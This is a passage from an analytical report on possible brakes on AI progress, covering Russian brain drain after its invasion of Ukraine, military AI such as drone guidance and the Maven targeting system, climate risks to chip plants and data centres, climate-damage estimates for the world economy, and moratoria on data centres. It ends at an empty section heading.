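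*Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) tracked very active software developers who had listed a location in Russia a year before it invaded Ukraine. By November 2022, 11.1% of them listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of developers in comparable countries nearby. Another 13.2% had hidden their location, compared with 2.4% in the nearby countries, which makes emigration harder to count. The war may have driven out about 8% of these developers in Russia, or as many as 19% if the additional developers who hid their location also left.

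Russian officials say that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned. Many probably never will. *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia* (2020) cites Yurevich and Aushkap's finding that the large majority of computer and information scientists who had emigrated earlier stayed away.

The number of conference papers with at least one author in Russia also fell, from 35,000 in 2021 to 20,000 in 2022, according to Re: Russia (2024). This drop is especially relevant to AI because the field publishes much of its best work at conferences.

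In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Ding (2026) counts over 60,000 fewer researchers publishing from inside Russia in 2023 than in 2021. Only about 5,500 left and published abroad in 2023, so most of the others seem to have stopped publishing without leaving. Some of the drop may be due to papers that were slow to reach the database. Ding also reports that emigration accelerated after 2022, but the data end in 2023, so this trend is just the difference between two years.

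The best causal estimate covers economists, who don't need laboratories. Sánchez Bachiller (2025), in *The academic cost of international conflict*, matched economists at Russian institutions with similar economists elsewhere. After the invasion, the Russian group published 9.4% fewer journal articles, mostly because it published less in English-language journals. Its total output, including work outside journals, did not fall. The drop in journal articles is much smaller than the 30% drop among American biochemists after 1914, perhaps because the Russians could still read foreign research.

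The war caused only part of the decline. Russia's share of the world's papers had been shrinking since 2019, according to a London School of Economics analysis (2024). Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights and courts, which were holding back Russian technology companies long before 2022. He argues that the war and sanctions widened an existing gap. His explanation is plausible, but weak property rights and courts can't explain an 84% fall in chip imports.

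Russian companies have kept developing AI partly by building on Chinese work. Four of the five main Russian models that bne IntelliNews lists are based on Qwen, a model whose trained weights the Chinese company Alibaba has released for anyone to use. Yandex, the Russian search company, has written that starting from Qwen cuts training time about tenfold. Scientists in 1914 had no equivalent to these downloadable models.

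Some observers are more optimistic about Russian AI. The think tank Gateway House argues that the sector should have collapsed but did not. In bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), industry leaders estimate that they are about six months behind foreign rivals. Researchers at the Moscow institute Skoltech (2026) have written more than 300 papers for leading AI conferences since 2020.

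But the six-month figure is hard to believe. The best Russian model ranked only 25th on a leaderboard for Russian-language use, To Vima reports. Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while four American companies planned at least $635 billion of capital spending for 2026. Russia can still use and adapt AI, but it has little chance of developing frontier models.

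Some of what Russia lost moved to other countries. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, set up Nebius in the Netherlands, and in 2025 it signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Global AI progress sped up while Russia fell behind. A war that cut off the United States or Taiwan would do more to slow global progress.

### Technology companies in Ukraine and Israel

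Ukraine's technology companies held up better than its universities. Exports of IT services rose slightly in 2022, to a little over $7 billion, then fell in the next two years. Programmers could work from western Ukraine or abroad, and offices ran on generators during power cuts.

Ukraine's research spending had fallen by 38.5% by 2022, and the war had displaced about 12% of its scholars, according to figures that Ding cites. Researchers who stayed published more on economic recovery, education and farming, and less on several branches of physics. Those who left did more particle physics, where large international laboratories could take them in, and less medical research that needs particular patients or equipment. AI researchers should be among the easier to relocate, because a new employer can give them computing power on the first day. But Ding finds that Ukrainian emigrants often struggle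 to get leading roles on research teams.

Israel called up around 300,000 reservists in October 2023, including many engineers, and some start-ups lost key staff for months. Foreign buyers soon returned, and in March 2025 Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security company with Israeli founders and a large engineering staff in Israel.

Both countries were under attack but could still sell to Western customers and buy Western computing power. Russia suffered far less damage at home than Ukraine did, but it lost access to chips and customers. The comparison suggests that a technology industry can survive bombardment more easily than isolation, though three countries are too few to prove much, and none of them was leading AI development before its war.

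### AI for the battlefield

Russian and Ukrainian forces jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Engineers on both sides have responded by putting small image-recognition models on the drones. Once a pilot picks a target, the drone can steer the rest of the way without a signal. These models need very little of the compute that large models use, so they run on cheap chips. Russia can therefore field AI weapons even though it trails in AI research. Sokolov reports in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that Russia is producing these weapons on an industrial scale with smuggled parts.

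The American military relies on a much larger system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other data so that commanders can find and choose targets faster. In 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026. A Pentagon official told a conference in September that the number had grown to more than 100,000 after the Iran war began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

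With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and the Pentagon counts 13,000 American strikes in 38 days. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

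The strikes had not won the war by November, although the American commander reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had nearly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with military success.

These priorities affect what engineers build. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that would prevent harm to civilians, so they don't get them. Consistent with his point, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

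### Whether military demand speeds up AI

Military money could advance AI as radar contracts advanced electronics. Armed forces pay for work that has no commercial buyer yet, such as drones that navigate without a signal, and civilian companies can later use the results in delivery robots or farm machinery. A doubling of Maven's users also brings in revenue, and the Pentagon had already raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025.

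So far, though, knowledge has mostly flowed from civilian developers to the military. During the first strikes on Iran, Maven reportedly ran on Claude, the general-purpose model that Anthropic sells to civilians. The military bought something that private investors had already paid to develop. That purchase helps the developer's finances, but it is much weaker evidence of faster progress than a new radar laboratory was in 1940.

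Military and civilian AI developers compete most visibly for compute. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called compute one of the department's biggest challenges. The department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it wants Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of government-owned sites, with smaller units in containers for troops in the field (Harper). While chips and memory are scarce, processors used at these secret sites are unavailable to civilian developers. Secrecy also limits what others can learn from the work, and evidence from the First World War suggests that losing access to the best research sets researchers back.

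Military spending on AI is still small compared with private investment. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 2% of the roughly $700 billion that the biggest technology companies were expected to invest that year. To fund an eighth of that investment, matching the Office of Scientific Research and Development's peak share of patents, the government would have to spend nearly $90 billion a year. Military demand probably has little effect on the pace of general AI progress at present, but it strongly influences specialised fields such as drone guidance.

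A chip shortage could quickly raise the military's share of new AI chips. Suppose the military takes 2% of them, and a war over Taiwan then removes 90% of the supply. The same order would take 20% of what is left. A government at war would probably want more chips than before, and American law already lets the US government put defence orders ahead of civilian ones.

### How far the historical evidence applies to AI

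The historical studies mostly concern professors who published their findings. Today companies do most frontier AI research and keep many of their best methods secret. These methods spread when employees change jobs, so losing people is at least as serious as it was in 1933. An open boycott might matter less, because rivals already see only part of one another's work.

AI also needs far more capital than the science in these studies. The OSRD's entire wartime spending, in 2022 dollars, was less than 1.5% of what the largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Waldinger's four-to-one ratio between people and equipment comes from departments that could do good work with modest laboratories. It probably overstates how much people matter relative to machines in AI, where even a brilliant team could train very little without chips. This bias may be growing as AI systems take over more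 of the research, because a developer with plenty of chips could use AI to replace part of a lost team.

AI also depends more on trade than radar did in the Second World War. In 1940 the United States could make radar sets largely in its own factories, which no enemy could easily reach. Making AI processors depends on several countries, so a government that funded more research during a war, as Roosevelt did, would get much less AI for its money under a blockade.

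## Climate hazards to chip plants and data centres

Floods, heatwaves and droughts can also stop chip plants and data centres. They happen far more often than wars between great powers, so insurers and engineers have real losses to study. But the best-known risk figures come from hazard maps rather than from those losses, and the figures vary widely. In studies published in June 2026, one company put the share of data centres at risk at 79% and another put it at about 6%. Both companies sell climate-risk data, so they have little reason to understate the risk.

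### How analysts make a hazard map

1. They collect site locations. XDI, one of the two companies, took 2,595 planned data centres from a commercial directory.
2. They look up each location in climate projections, which give the yearly chance of a flood of a certain depth or a wind of a certain speed.
3. They apply a damage curve, which gives the share of a building's value that each depth or speed would destroy.
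4. They assume a building standard, because developers rarely publish engineering details.

The expected yearly loss is then the sum, over all the possible events, of

(chance of the event) × (share of the building's value lost).

Suppose a site has a 2% yearly chance of a half-metre flood that does 20% damage, and a 0.5% chance of a 1.5-metre flood that does 60% damage. The expected loss is

0.02 × 0.20 + 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.7% a year.

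If the builder raises the floor by a metre, the smaller flood causes no damage and the larger one causes only 20% damage, so the loss falls to 0.1%. The climate is the same in both cases, so a map can show very different risks depending on what its makers assume about buildings.

### Why one study finds 79% and the other 6%

First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) finds that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in places with heat or drought stress, and 79% is in places exposed to flood, wind or wildfire. XDI's *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026) measures risk of damage rather than exposure to hazards, and finds that 154 of the 2,595 planned sites (5.9%) are at high risk.

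| | First Street | XDI |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Capacity in 97 data-centre markets | Planned sites |
| Where it measures hazards | Across the market | At the site |
| Flood and wind | At least 7.5% of the area flooded, or winds of at least 55 mph | Expected damage of at least 1% of the building's replacement cost a year, from all hazards together |
| Heat and drought | At least 50 days a year above 90°F (32°C), or 15 weeks of drought in a row | Heat rated separately and left out of the 6% |

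The first study counts a market and all its data centres as exposed to flooding even if nine tenths of the market's land would stay dry, so data centres on high ground can be included. The thresholds are also easy to cross. If heat and drought stress were unrelated to the other hazards, about 90% of the world's capacity would exceed at least one threshold, which would make the exposure label little help in choosing a site.

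The 6% figure comes from a much stricter test, since damage of 1% a year adds up to 30% of a building's cost over 30 years. But it also assumes weak construction. Under a more resilient construction standard, XDI's country figures add up to between 34 and 49 high-risk sites, which is less than 2% of the total. The range comes from rounding in the American figure.

The 6% figure is too low in other ways. It leaves out the servers. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) notes that a site costing $20 billion to build can cost twice that once the processors and other equipment are installed. The figure also leaves out heat. XDI rates at least 75% of planned sites in Brazil, India, Mexico, Indonesia and Spain as at high risk of disruption from heat, though by a standard that allows only 1.6 hours of downtime a year.

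The studies also disagree about which places are dangerous. First Street ranks Johor in Malaysia as the riskiest of its 97 markets and puts Stockholm, Copenhagen and Oslo among the ten safest. XDI finds that none of Malaysia's 18 planned sites is at high risk of damage, while 12% of those in Norway and Finland are, three times the American share. First Street's report ranks London as the second-safest market but also uses it as the main example of a heat outage. Data centres there failed in 2022 because their builders had planned for mild summers, a weakness that counting hot days doesn't reveal.

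Maps also miss off-site failures. XDI modelled 138 European data centres and found that expected downtime rose tenfold, to nearly 2% of the year, once it included power networks, roads and suppliers. Including these should raise the estimate, but nearly 2% is hard to believe, since 2% of a year is 175 hours. The model projects that downtime will triple by 2100, so even if the 2% describes the end of the century, the average European data centre would already be losing nearly 60 hours a year, when outages a third as long make international news.

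### The $81 billion estimate

The World Economic Forum's *The $3.3 trillion climate question* suggests that climate hazards could add $81 billion a year to the world's data centre costs by 2035, and $168 billion by 2065. Extreme heat accounts for more than two thirds of the cumulative losses. The Forum based these figures on data from S&P, which sells climate-risk data.

The largest data-centre companies had committed at least $750 billion to the sector by late June 2026 (Bove, 2026, *This summer's heat is a live stress test for data centers*). An extra $81 billion a year would be about 11% of that. Investors would dislike a cost of that size, but they have accepted much larger increases in the price of memory and power equipment.

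The estimate is probably too high for the data centres it covers. The Forum describes its total of $3.3 trillion by 2055 as a cost to data centres already in operation. If heat makes up two thirds of the yearly figure too, it would cost them $54 billion in 2035. That is more than the entire 2025 power bill for all data centres, which was $39 billion for 485 terawatt-hours at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling is only part of that bill, so lost business and repairs would have to make up most of the difference, and nobody has recorded heat losses on anything like that scale. Insurance premiums also suggest the estimate is too high. Data centres worldwide pay $10.6 billion a year in premiums, according to a figure Swiss Re cites, and these cover fire and many other losses besides weather.

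A much larger fleet in 2035 could still incur $81 billion in costs, but the companies' spending and revenue would also have grown, so the share would be well below 11%.

### Copper and drought

Chipmakers build the tiny wires in a chip from copper, and copper mines need a lot of water. In 2025 the consultancy PwC, which sells advice on climate risk, warned that the share of the world's chip production relying on copper at risk from drought would rise from 7% to 32% by 2035. PwC's *Climate change threatens the world's most critical technology* puts the share in 2050 at 42% if emissions fall quickly and 58% if they stay high.

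PwC used trade data to trace where the five largest chip-making places get their copper, then checked the climate at the mines. It counts copper as at risk if the mine will be in severe drought at least 20% of the time. The trade data cover all the copper a country buys, including copper for plumbing, cars and power lines. The 32% is therefore based on national copper supplies, of which chips use very little.

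Being at risk is also a long way from being lost. Suppose the mines at risk are in severe drought exactly 20% of the time and produce a tenth less copper during those spells. The average loss is

0.32 × 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.6%.

Longer droughts or deeper cuts would raise this number, and several mines could have a bad year at the same time. But mine owners can adapt. All the copper that PwC considers at risk today comes from Chile, which has already built 22 desalination plants and has more under construction. One cost $2 billion and supplies the country's second-largest copper mine.

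Chips use very little copper. The wiring on a standard 30-centimetre wafer weighs about 6 grams, on the generous assumption that it would make a solid sheet 10 micrometres thick. An ordinary car contains 19 kilograms of copper, according to PwC, which is enough for the wiring on 3,000 wafers. If the world's fabs process 150 million such wafers a year, the wiring takes under 1,000 tonnes, while mines produce more than 20 million tonnes. Fabs also waste some copper, and packaging needs more of it than the wiring does, but even a hundred times the wiring total would be less than half a percent of mine output.

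At $12,000 a tonne, the 6 grams of copper used to wire an advanced wafer cost about 7 cents, and the wafer sells for well over $10,000. If copper became ten times as expensive, the wiring would cost less than a dollar more, so chipmakers could outbid almost anyone for it, as they did for helium in 2026. Fabs could conceivably run short of the very pure copper they need, but the cause would be a problem at a few refineries and would have little to do with drought at the mines. Expensive copper would hurt AI much more by raising the price of the cables and transformers that bring power to data centres.

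### What extreme weather has done to chip plants

No typhoon made landfall in Taiwan in 2020, for the first time in 56 years, and by the spring of 2021 some of the island's reservoirs were almost empty. The government cut water supplies to large industrial users in the worst-hit areas by up to 15% and stopped irrigating large areas of farmland. TSMC brought in water by tanker and recycled more of its own. It reported no lost production, and its 2021 revenue grew by about a quarter in dollars. Heavy rain in June ended the shortage.

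Recycling explains much of this, as it later did in the helium shortage. A fab that reuses 85% of its water can buy 15% less by raising its reuse rate to just over 87%. Further cuts would be harder, because the remaining wastewater is the dirtiest. The fabs also got through the drought partly because rice farmers went without irrigation, for which they received compensation.

The Texas freeze of February 2021 did much more damage. As the grid failed, the power company in Austin told its biggest customers to shut down, including the fabs of Samsung, NXP and Infineon. The blackouts lasted days, but Samsung took about six weeks to return to normal. The shutdown affected about 71,000 of its wafers and cost it 300 to 400 billion won (roughly $270 million to $360 million). NXP was closed for about a month and estimated that it lost around $100 million in revenue, while Infineon did not expect to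 return to full output until June. Fabs take so long to restart because a sudden stop can spoil the wafers in process and let dirt into the clean rooms, and engineers then have to retest the machines. Scientists disagree about whether warming makes such freezes more or less common, but any long power failure, including one caused by a heatwave, can do similar damage to a fab.

More recently, an earthquake forced TSMC to shut its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in late July 2026. The plant was fully back to normal a week later, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (2026) reports that an analyst expected little effect on the company's quarterly revenue.

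Two companies near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, mine most of the world's purest quartz, which is used to make the crucibles that hold molten silicon while it forms crystals for wafers. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, cutting power and damaging roads and the railway. Sibelco, the larger of the two companies, restarted production about two weeks later, and crucible makers had stocks to cover the gap. No major chipmaker reported losing output, although commentators had warned of a chip crisis. A flood that wrecked the processing plants would have been far more serious, because substitutes of the same purity are scarce.

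### What heat has done to data centres

In July 2022 temperatures in England passed 40°C for the first time, beating the old record by more than 1.5°C. Part of Google's cooling system in London failed, and engineers switched off machines to prevent damage. TechRadar's *Google says it shut down a key data center* puts the total disruption at 18 hours and 23 minutes. Google's staff worsened the disruption by accidentally routing traffic away from all three of its London zones when only one was affected. At Oracle, two cooling units broke down when they had to run beyond their design limits, according to ITPro's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues*.

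A London hospital group suffered more than Google or Oracle. openDemocracy's *Tech meltdown caused by UK heatwave cost London hospital £1.4m* reports that both of the group's data centres failed, which cost it £1.4 million and disrupted dozens of appointments. Staff wanted to hose down the overheated air conditioners but couldn't find a tap. The group needed weeks to restore all its systems, while Google and Oracle needed about a day. Spare equipment and better-prepared staff probably explain much of the difference.

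English hospitals had similar trouble in June 2026. The weather service issued its first three-day red warning for extreme heat, and several hospitals reported cooling and computer failures, according to Digital Health's *NHS hospitals declare critical incidents as heat causes IT failures* (2026). At one of them, in Portsmouth, several chillers broke down on 24 June. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) ended the emergency three days later, after engineers had restored full cooling.

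The 2026 evidence of climate damage is less clear for the big cloud companies. An Amazon data centre in northern Virginia overheated and lost power on 7 May, and the crypto exchange Coinbase couldn't process transactions for almost seven hours (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* noted at the time that Amazon hadn't said whether faulty equipment or the heat outside was to blame, so it is too early to count the outage as climate damage.

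A data centre can overheat without hot weather. On 15 July a three-millisecond voltage drop knocked out the controls of a cooling system at a site that Google uses in the Netherlands, and the spare system was unavailable because of building work. The hall reached 44°C within about two hours, and customers had almost 15 hours of disruption (Google Cloud, 2026), nearly as long as the London outage.

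Floods have so far caused less downtime than one might expect from the maps. During the 2025 Texas floods, damaged substations and blocked roads kept repair crews away and forced data centres to rely on diesel generators for longer than usual. First Street uses the floods as a case study but gives no downtime or loss figures for any particular site.

### What the loss records add

Severe weather has become the biggest source of losses in Zurich's portfolio of American data-centre construction projects, the insurer told CNBC. It caused about a third of all claims over three years (Malay Mail, 2026). This figure may not apply to finished data centres, because a half-built one with an open roof is much easier for a storm to damage.

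Swiss Re cites fifteen years of loss records from another insurer, FM, in which fire caused 42% of data-centre losses by cost, and escaped water and other liquids caused nearly 24%. Everything else, including weather, caused about a third. The records mostly cover older and smaller buildings, though. New campuses stand close together on cheap land in places such as Texas, where one tornado or hurricane could hit several at once. Swiss Re estimates that around 40% of American capacity may be in zones with frequent tornadoes.

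The number of outages per site has fallen for five years running, according to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026), although the improvement has slowed. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports a rising total, which can happen while the rate per site falls because there are many more data centres than in 2024. Neither figure is evidence that hotter summers have made the average data centre less reliable so far.

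### Adaptation and its limits

Many of the remedies are cheap compared with the equipment they protect. Walls that separate hot and cold air can make cooling up to 40% more efficient, according to the World Economic Forum, and in cool weather operators can use outside air instead of chillers. Hardware makers are also raising the temperature their machines can tolerate. Nvidia's new servers accept coolant at 45°C, and each extra degree cuts the energy used for cooling by 4%, according to 快科技's Chinese news item *全球近八成算力受气候灾害威胁 极端高温重创AI数据中心运营* (2026). If that rate held, ten extra degrees would save about a third. Outside air at 40°C can still cool a liquid at 45°C, so such servers could have kept running in London in 2022 with less use of chillers.

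Stronger buildings can avoid much of the flood risk. In XDI's model, the more resilient standard cuts the share of planned Dutch sites at high risk from 25% to zero. But all six planned sites in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, on France's Atlantic coast, are at high risk from the sea whatever the standard, so their developers would do better to build elsewhere.

Moving is often difficult, because developers choose sites mainly for power, land and permits. Northern Virginia is in the highest risk group on First Street's map, and companies keep building there. The same report cites an estimate that 30% to 50% of the projects due to open in 2026 could be late, and it lists power, land and permits as the causes of construction delays. Developers who choose a riskier site with a quick grid connection may be making a sensible choice, since a late opening loses them months of operation and a heat outage usually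 loses them hours. Water supply also constrains the choice of site, and some governments limit how much water or power a data centre may use.

### How much time weather could cost AI

These losses would delay AI developers by the time the compute stock takes to make them up. If the stock multiplies by 2.5 each year, the rate used for a Taiwan cutoff, the delay would be only about eight days even if every data centre in the world had the 2% downtime that XDI models for Europe. If the whole $81 billion came out of this year's spending and left the stock 11% smaller, the delay would be about six and a half weeks.

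A storm or heatwave that blacked out all of Taiwan would be far worse for chip plants than any on record. If every fab there needed six weeks to recover, as Samsung's did in Texas, 90% of new AI chips would be missing for those six weeks. The stock of AI chips at the end of the year would then be about 6% smaller than planned, a delay of a little under a month. Some developers would be affected more, especially any that had been about to start a large training run.

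The evidence therefore points to higher costs and delays of days or weeks, and none of it suggests a halt. Weather rarely destroys a fab or kills its engineers, so production resumes. The main exception might be a multi-year drought in Taiwan. Fabs there kept running in 2021 because farmers gave up water for a season, but a longer drought could force the government to choose between supplying water to fabs and to homes.

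## Climate damage to the economy and limits on data centres

Climate change could also slow AI without damaging fabs or data centres. It could make the world poorer, leaving companies and lenders with less to invest, or add to public opposition to data centres, which need a lot of power and often a lot of water.

### How economists estimate lost output

Economists have to estimate how large the world economy would be without climate change, because nobody can observe it. *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a German fact sheet from the Science Media Center, explains that a loss of 5% in 2100 usually means output is 5% below what it would otherwise have been that year, not 5% below today's. The economy could still be much larger than it is now.

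One approach is to combine published estimates. DICE-2023, a widely used model of climate and the economy, starts from a loss of 1.62% of output at 3°C of warming. It adds 1% for tipping points (abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet) and 0.5% for damage the studies left out, for a total of 3.12%. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) compares this with an analysis of 69 published estimates, which gives about 2.1%.

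Another approach uses past weather. In its simplest form, economists fit an equation to many countries and years:

growth of country i in year t = aᵢ + bₜ + c × (temperature of country i in year t) + error.

The term aᵢ accounts for lasting differences between countries, and bₜ for events that affect every country in the same year, such as a global recession. The number c is then the estimated effect of an unusually warm year on growth. Studies like this imply that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 1% to 3%.

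The economic cost of warming depends heavily on how long the damage lasts. If warming lowers output by 2% once, output stays 2% below what it would have been without warming. If it lowers annual growth by 0.2 percentage points, the gap reaches about 14% after 76 years. The Science Media Center says researchers haven't settled which is closer to the truth, though newer studies often assume that the effect on growth is temporary.

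Estimated losses also depend on how much warming is assumed. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) standardised eight studies and found US losses of 0.4% to 3.4% in 2100, or up to 16.5% with the most pessimistic study included. With the studies' own methods and a very high emissions scenario, losses were 1.6% to 13.8%, or up to 36.3% with that study included.

### Why one estimate is ten times larger

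Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that the usual equation omits most of the damage. Global warming affects all countries at once, so the term bₜ absorbs its common effects along with those of recessions, leaving only the effect of one country being warmer than usual compared with the others.

They used the temperature of the whole planet instead, including the oceans. It varies naturally from year to year, partly because of volcanic eruptions and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They separated these short-term changes from the long-run trend and tracked world output for ten years after each one. In data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a temperature rise scaled up to 1°C lowered output per person by 14% after six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 22%. In a smaller group of 43 countries, with data going back to 1860,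 the drop was 18%.

Those temperature changes partly faded, and after adjusting for this, Bilal and Känzig estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower world output by more than 20%. About half of the effect comes from droughts, storms, heavy rain and extreme heat, which become more common when global temperature rises. In their model, warming that reaches 3°C above preindustrial levels by 2100 leaves output per person 53% lower than it would have been without further warming (95% interval: 29% to 77%).

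The argument about bₜ is good, and the local studies probably do miss damage that all countries share. But with only one planet to study, even 160 years of data contain few large, independent changes in global temperature. Natural changes over a year or two are also far smaller than 1°C, so the headline figure is a large extrapolation. Bilal and Känzig got similar results when they controlled for recessions, left out El Niño and volcanoes, or used shorter periods. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they can't show that damage keeps rising at the same rate at 3°C. A loss above 3% per degree seems likely, but the evidence for 20% is much weaker.

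### The retracted *Nature* paper

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) estimated in *Nature* that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than it would be without further climate change. They used data on regions within countries and included the delayed effects of weather on growth. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, after people had opened it more than 300,000 times (Retraction Watch, 2025).

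Critics found that data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that, for 1995 to 1999, the dataset contained figures converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. Figures for later years came from another source, so Uzbekistan's output seemed to jump in 2000. Methods of this type usually square each error, which gives a few very large false changes a lot of influence. Jacob's *Major climate-GDP study under review after facing challenge* (2025) reports that removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss for 2100 from 62% to about a third of that.

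*Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (Schötz, 2025) raised a separate problem. The paper it criticised had understated its uncertainty by treating regions as more independent than they were. Regions in the same economy tend to boom and slump together, so a hundred of them contain much less information than a hundred independent cases.

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz corrected the data, added controls and allowed for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their estimate of economic damage by mid-century fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction. The researchers said they would submit the new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the new version still leaves out strong links between regions farther apart.

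The true loss may still be large despite the retraction. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* notes that the institute's own estimates, from different data, are of a similar size. The article also cites a critic who thinks the Potsdam method exaggerates losses by adding up delayed effects without letting them fade. The network of central banks that built the original estimate into its scenarios now warns users about the retraction.

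*Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a newer working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, points to a smaller but still substantial loss. It uses daily temperatures from 1,659 regions. Most projections assume that every day of the year warms by the same amount, but summers in much of the northern hemisphere are warming faster than the yearly average. Accounting for these seasonal differences lowers projected growth around mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points a year, about 16% of the damage in the simpler projection. Together, these figures imply a total loss of a little under 0.4 percentage points a year.

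### What the losses would mean for AI spending

Suppose output in 2050 is 17.4% lower than it would have been, and the loss builds up evenly over 26 years. The average cut in yearly growth is

1 − (1 − 0.174)^(1/26) ≈ 0.73%.

An economy that would have grown by 3% a year grows by about 2.2% instead, so by 2050 it is 78% larger than today instead of 116%.

| Estimate | Loss of world output | Average cut in yearly growth, in percentage points |
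|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023 | 3.1%, if warming reaches 3°C in 2100 | 0.04 |
| Fillon and colleagues | No total given | A little under 0.4, around mid-century |
| PIK, revised | 17.4% by 2050 (range 6–31%) | 0.7 (0.2–1.4) |
| Bilal and Känzig | 53% by 2100 (range 29–77%) | 1.0 (0.5–1.9) |

AI spending is growing far faster than any of these losses. The biggest technology firms are expected to increase investment by 75% in 2026. At that rate, spending would make up a loss of 0.73% in about five days and the full 17.4% in about four months. Bilal and Känzig estimate that world output per person would already be more than 20% higher without the warming since 1960. If they are right, the AI boom happened despite a loss of that size.

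Spending on AI chips and data centres can't keep growing 75% a year, though. It is already almost 1% of world output, and at that pace it would reach 100% within about nine years. Once AI spending grows only as fast as the economy, a 17% loss of output would mean roughly 17% less money for AI. That could matter in the 2040s, but it would have little effect on whether developers build much more capable AI in the next few years.

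Climate damage might affect investment more than output. Bilal and Känzig find that investment falls after the planet warms. Rebuilding also counts as output, so a country can record healthy growth after a flood even though it has less money for new projects. The Science Media Center lists more expensive borrowing and risks to banks among the indirect effects of climate change. AI companies borrow heavily, so a banking crisis after a series of disasters could hurt them within months, whereas the averages in the table are based on slow, steady losses. But PIK expects the largest losses in poor countries with low historical emissions, and most of the money for AI comes from rich ones.

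### Heat and research

Heat also makes people less productive. Kerlin (2026), in *The High Cost of Climate Change on Worker Productivity*, reports an estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 cost $41 in lost labour productivity. That is more than a quarter of the $149 per ton that Bilal and Känzig estimate for all damage using local temperatures. But the $41 figure covers workers in general, and programmers in air-conditioned offices are much less exposed to heat than farm workers or builders.

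In Baruffaldi and Gaessler's study of how disasters affect research, the scientists who suffered lasting losses were those with specialised equipment. AI researchers mostly use rented computers in other cities, so they would lose little more than a few days' work if their own office flooded. Heat might do more harm by disrupting the universities that train future researchers, particularly in India and other hot countries, though any effect on AI would be slow and hard to measure.

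### Bans and pauses on new data centres

Political opposition has stopped construction sooner than economic losses have. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that by August 2026, lawmakers in at least 15 American states had introduced bills to pause data centres, and more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted them. It also cites polls in which 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own communities.

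State governments have been more cautious than towns and counties:

- Maine's legislature passed a pause in April 2026 on new projects of 20 megawatts or more, to last until late 2027. The governor vetoed it ten days later (Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026)).
- New York's governor signed the first statewide pause on 14 July. It lasts up to a year and covers new projects above 50 megawatts. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the cost in its title.
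- Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which amounts to a moratorium in practice, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.
- In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, a state senator proposed a three-year pause in October.

New York's legislature wanted to go further. In June it had passed a one-year pause on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, which would also have kept finished sites from opening. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that in early December a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to the governor.

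Most local measures are temporary. A tracker by the National League of Cities lists only three permanent bans, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri (Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026)). Some measures do not block any planned project. Mansfield, Massachusetts, passed a ban although no developer had shown interest in the town, Bisnow reports.

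### Whether climate is the motive

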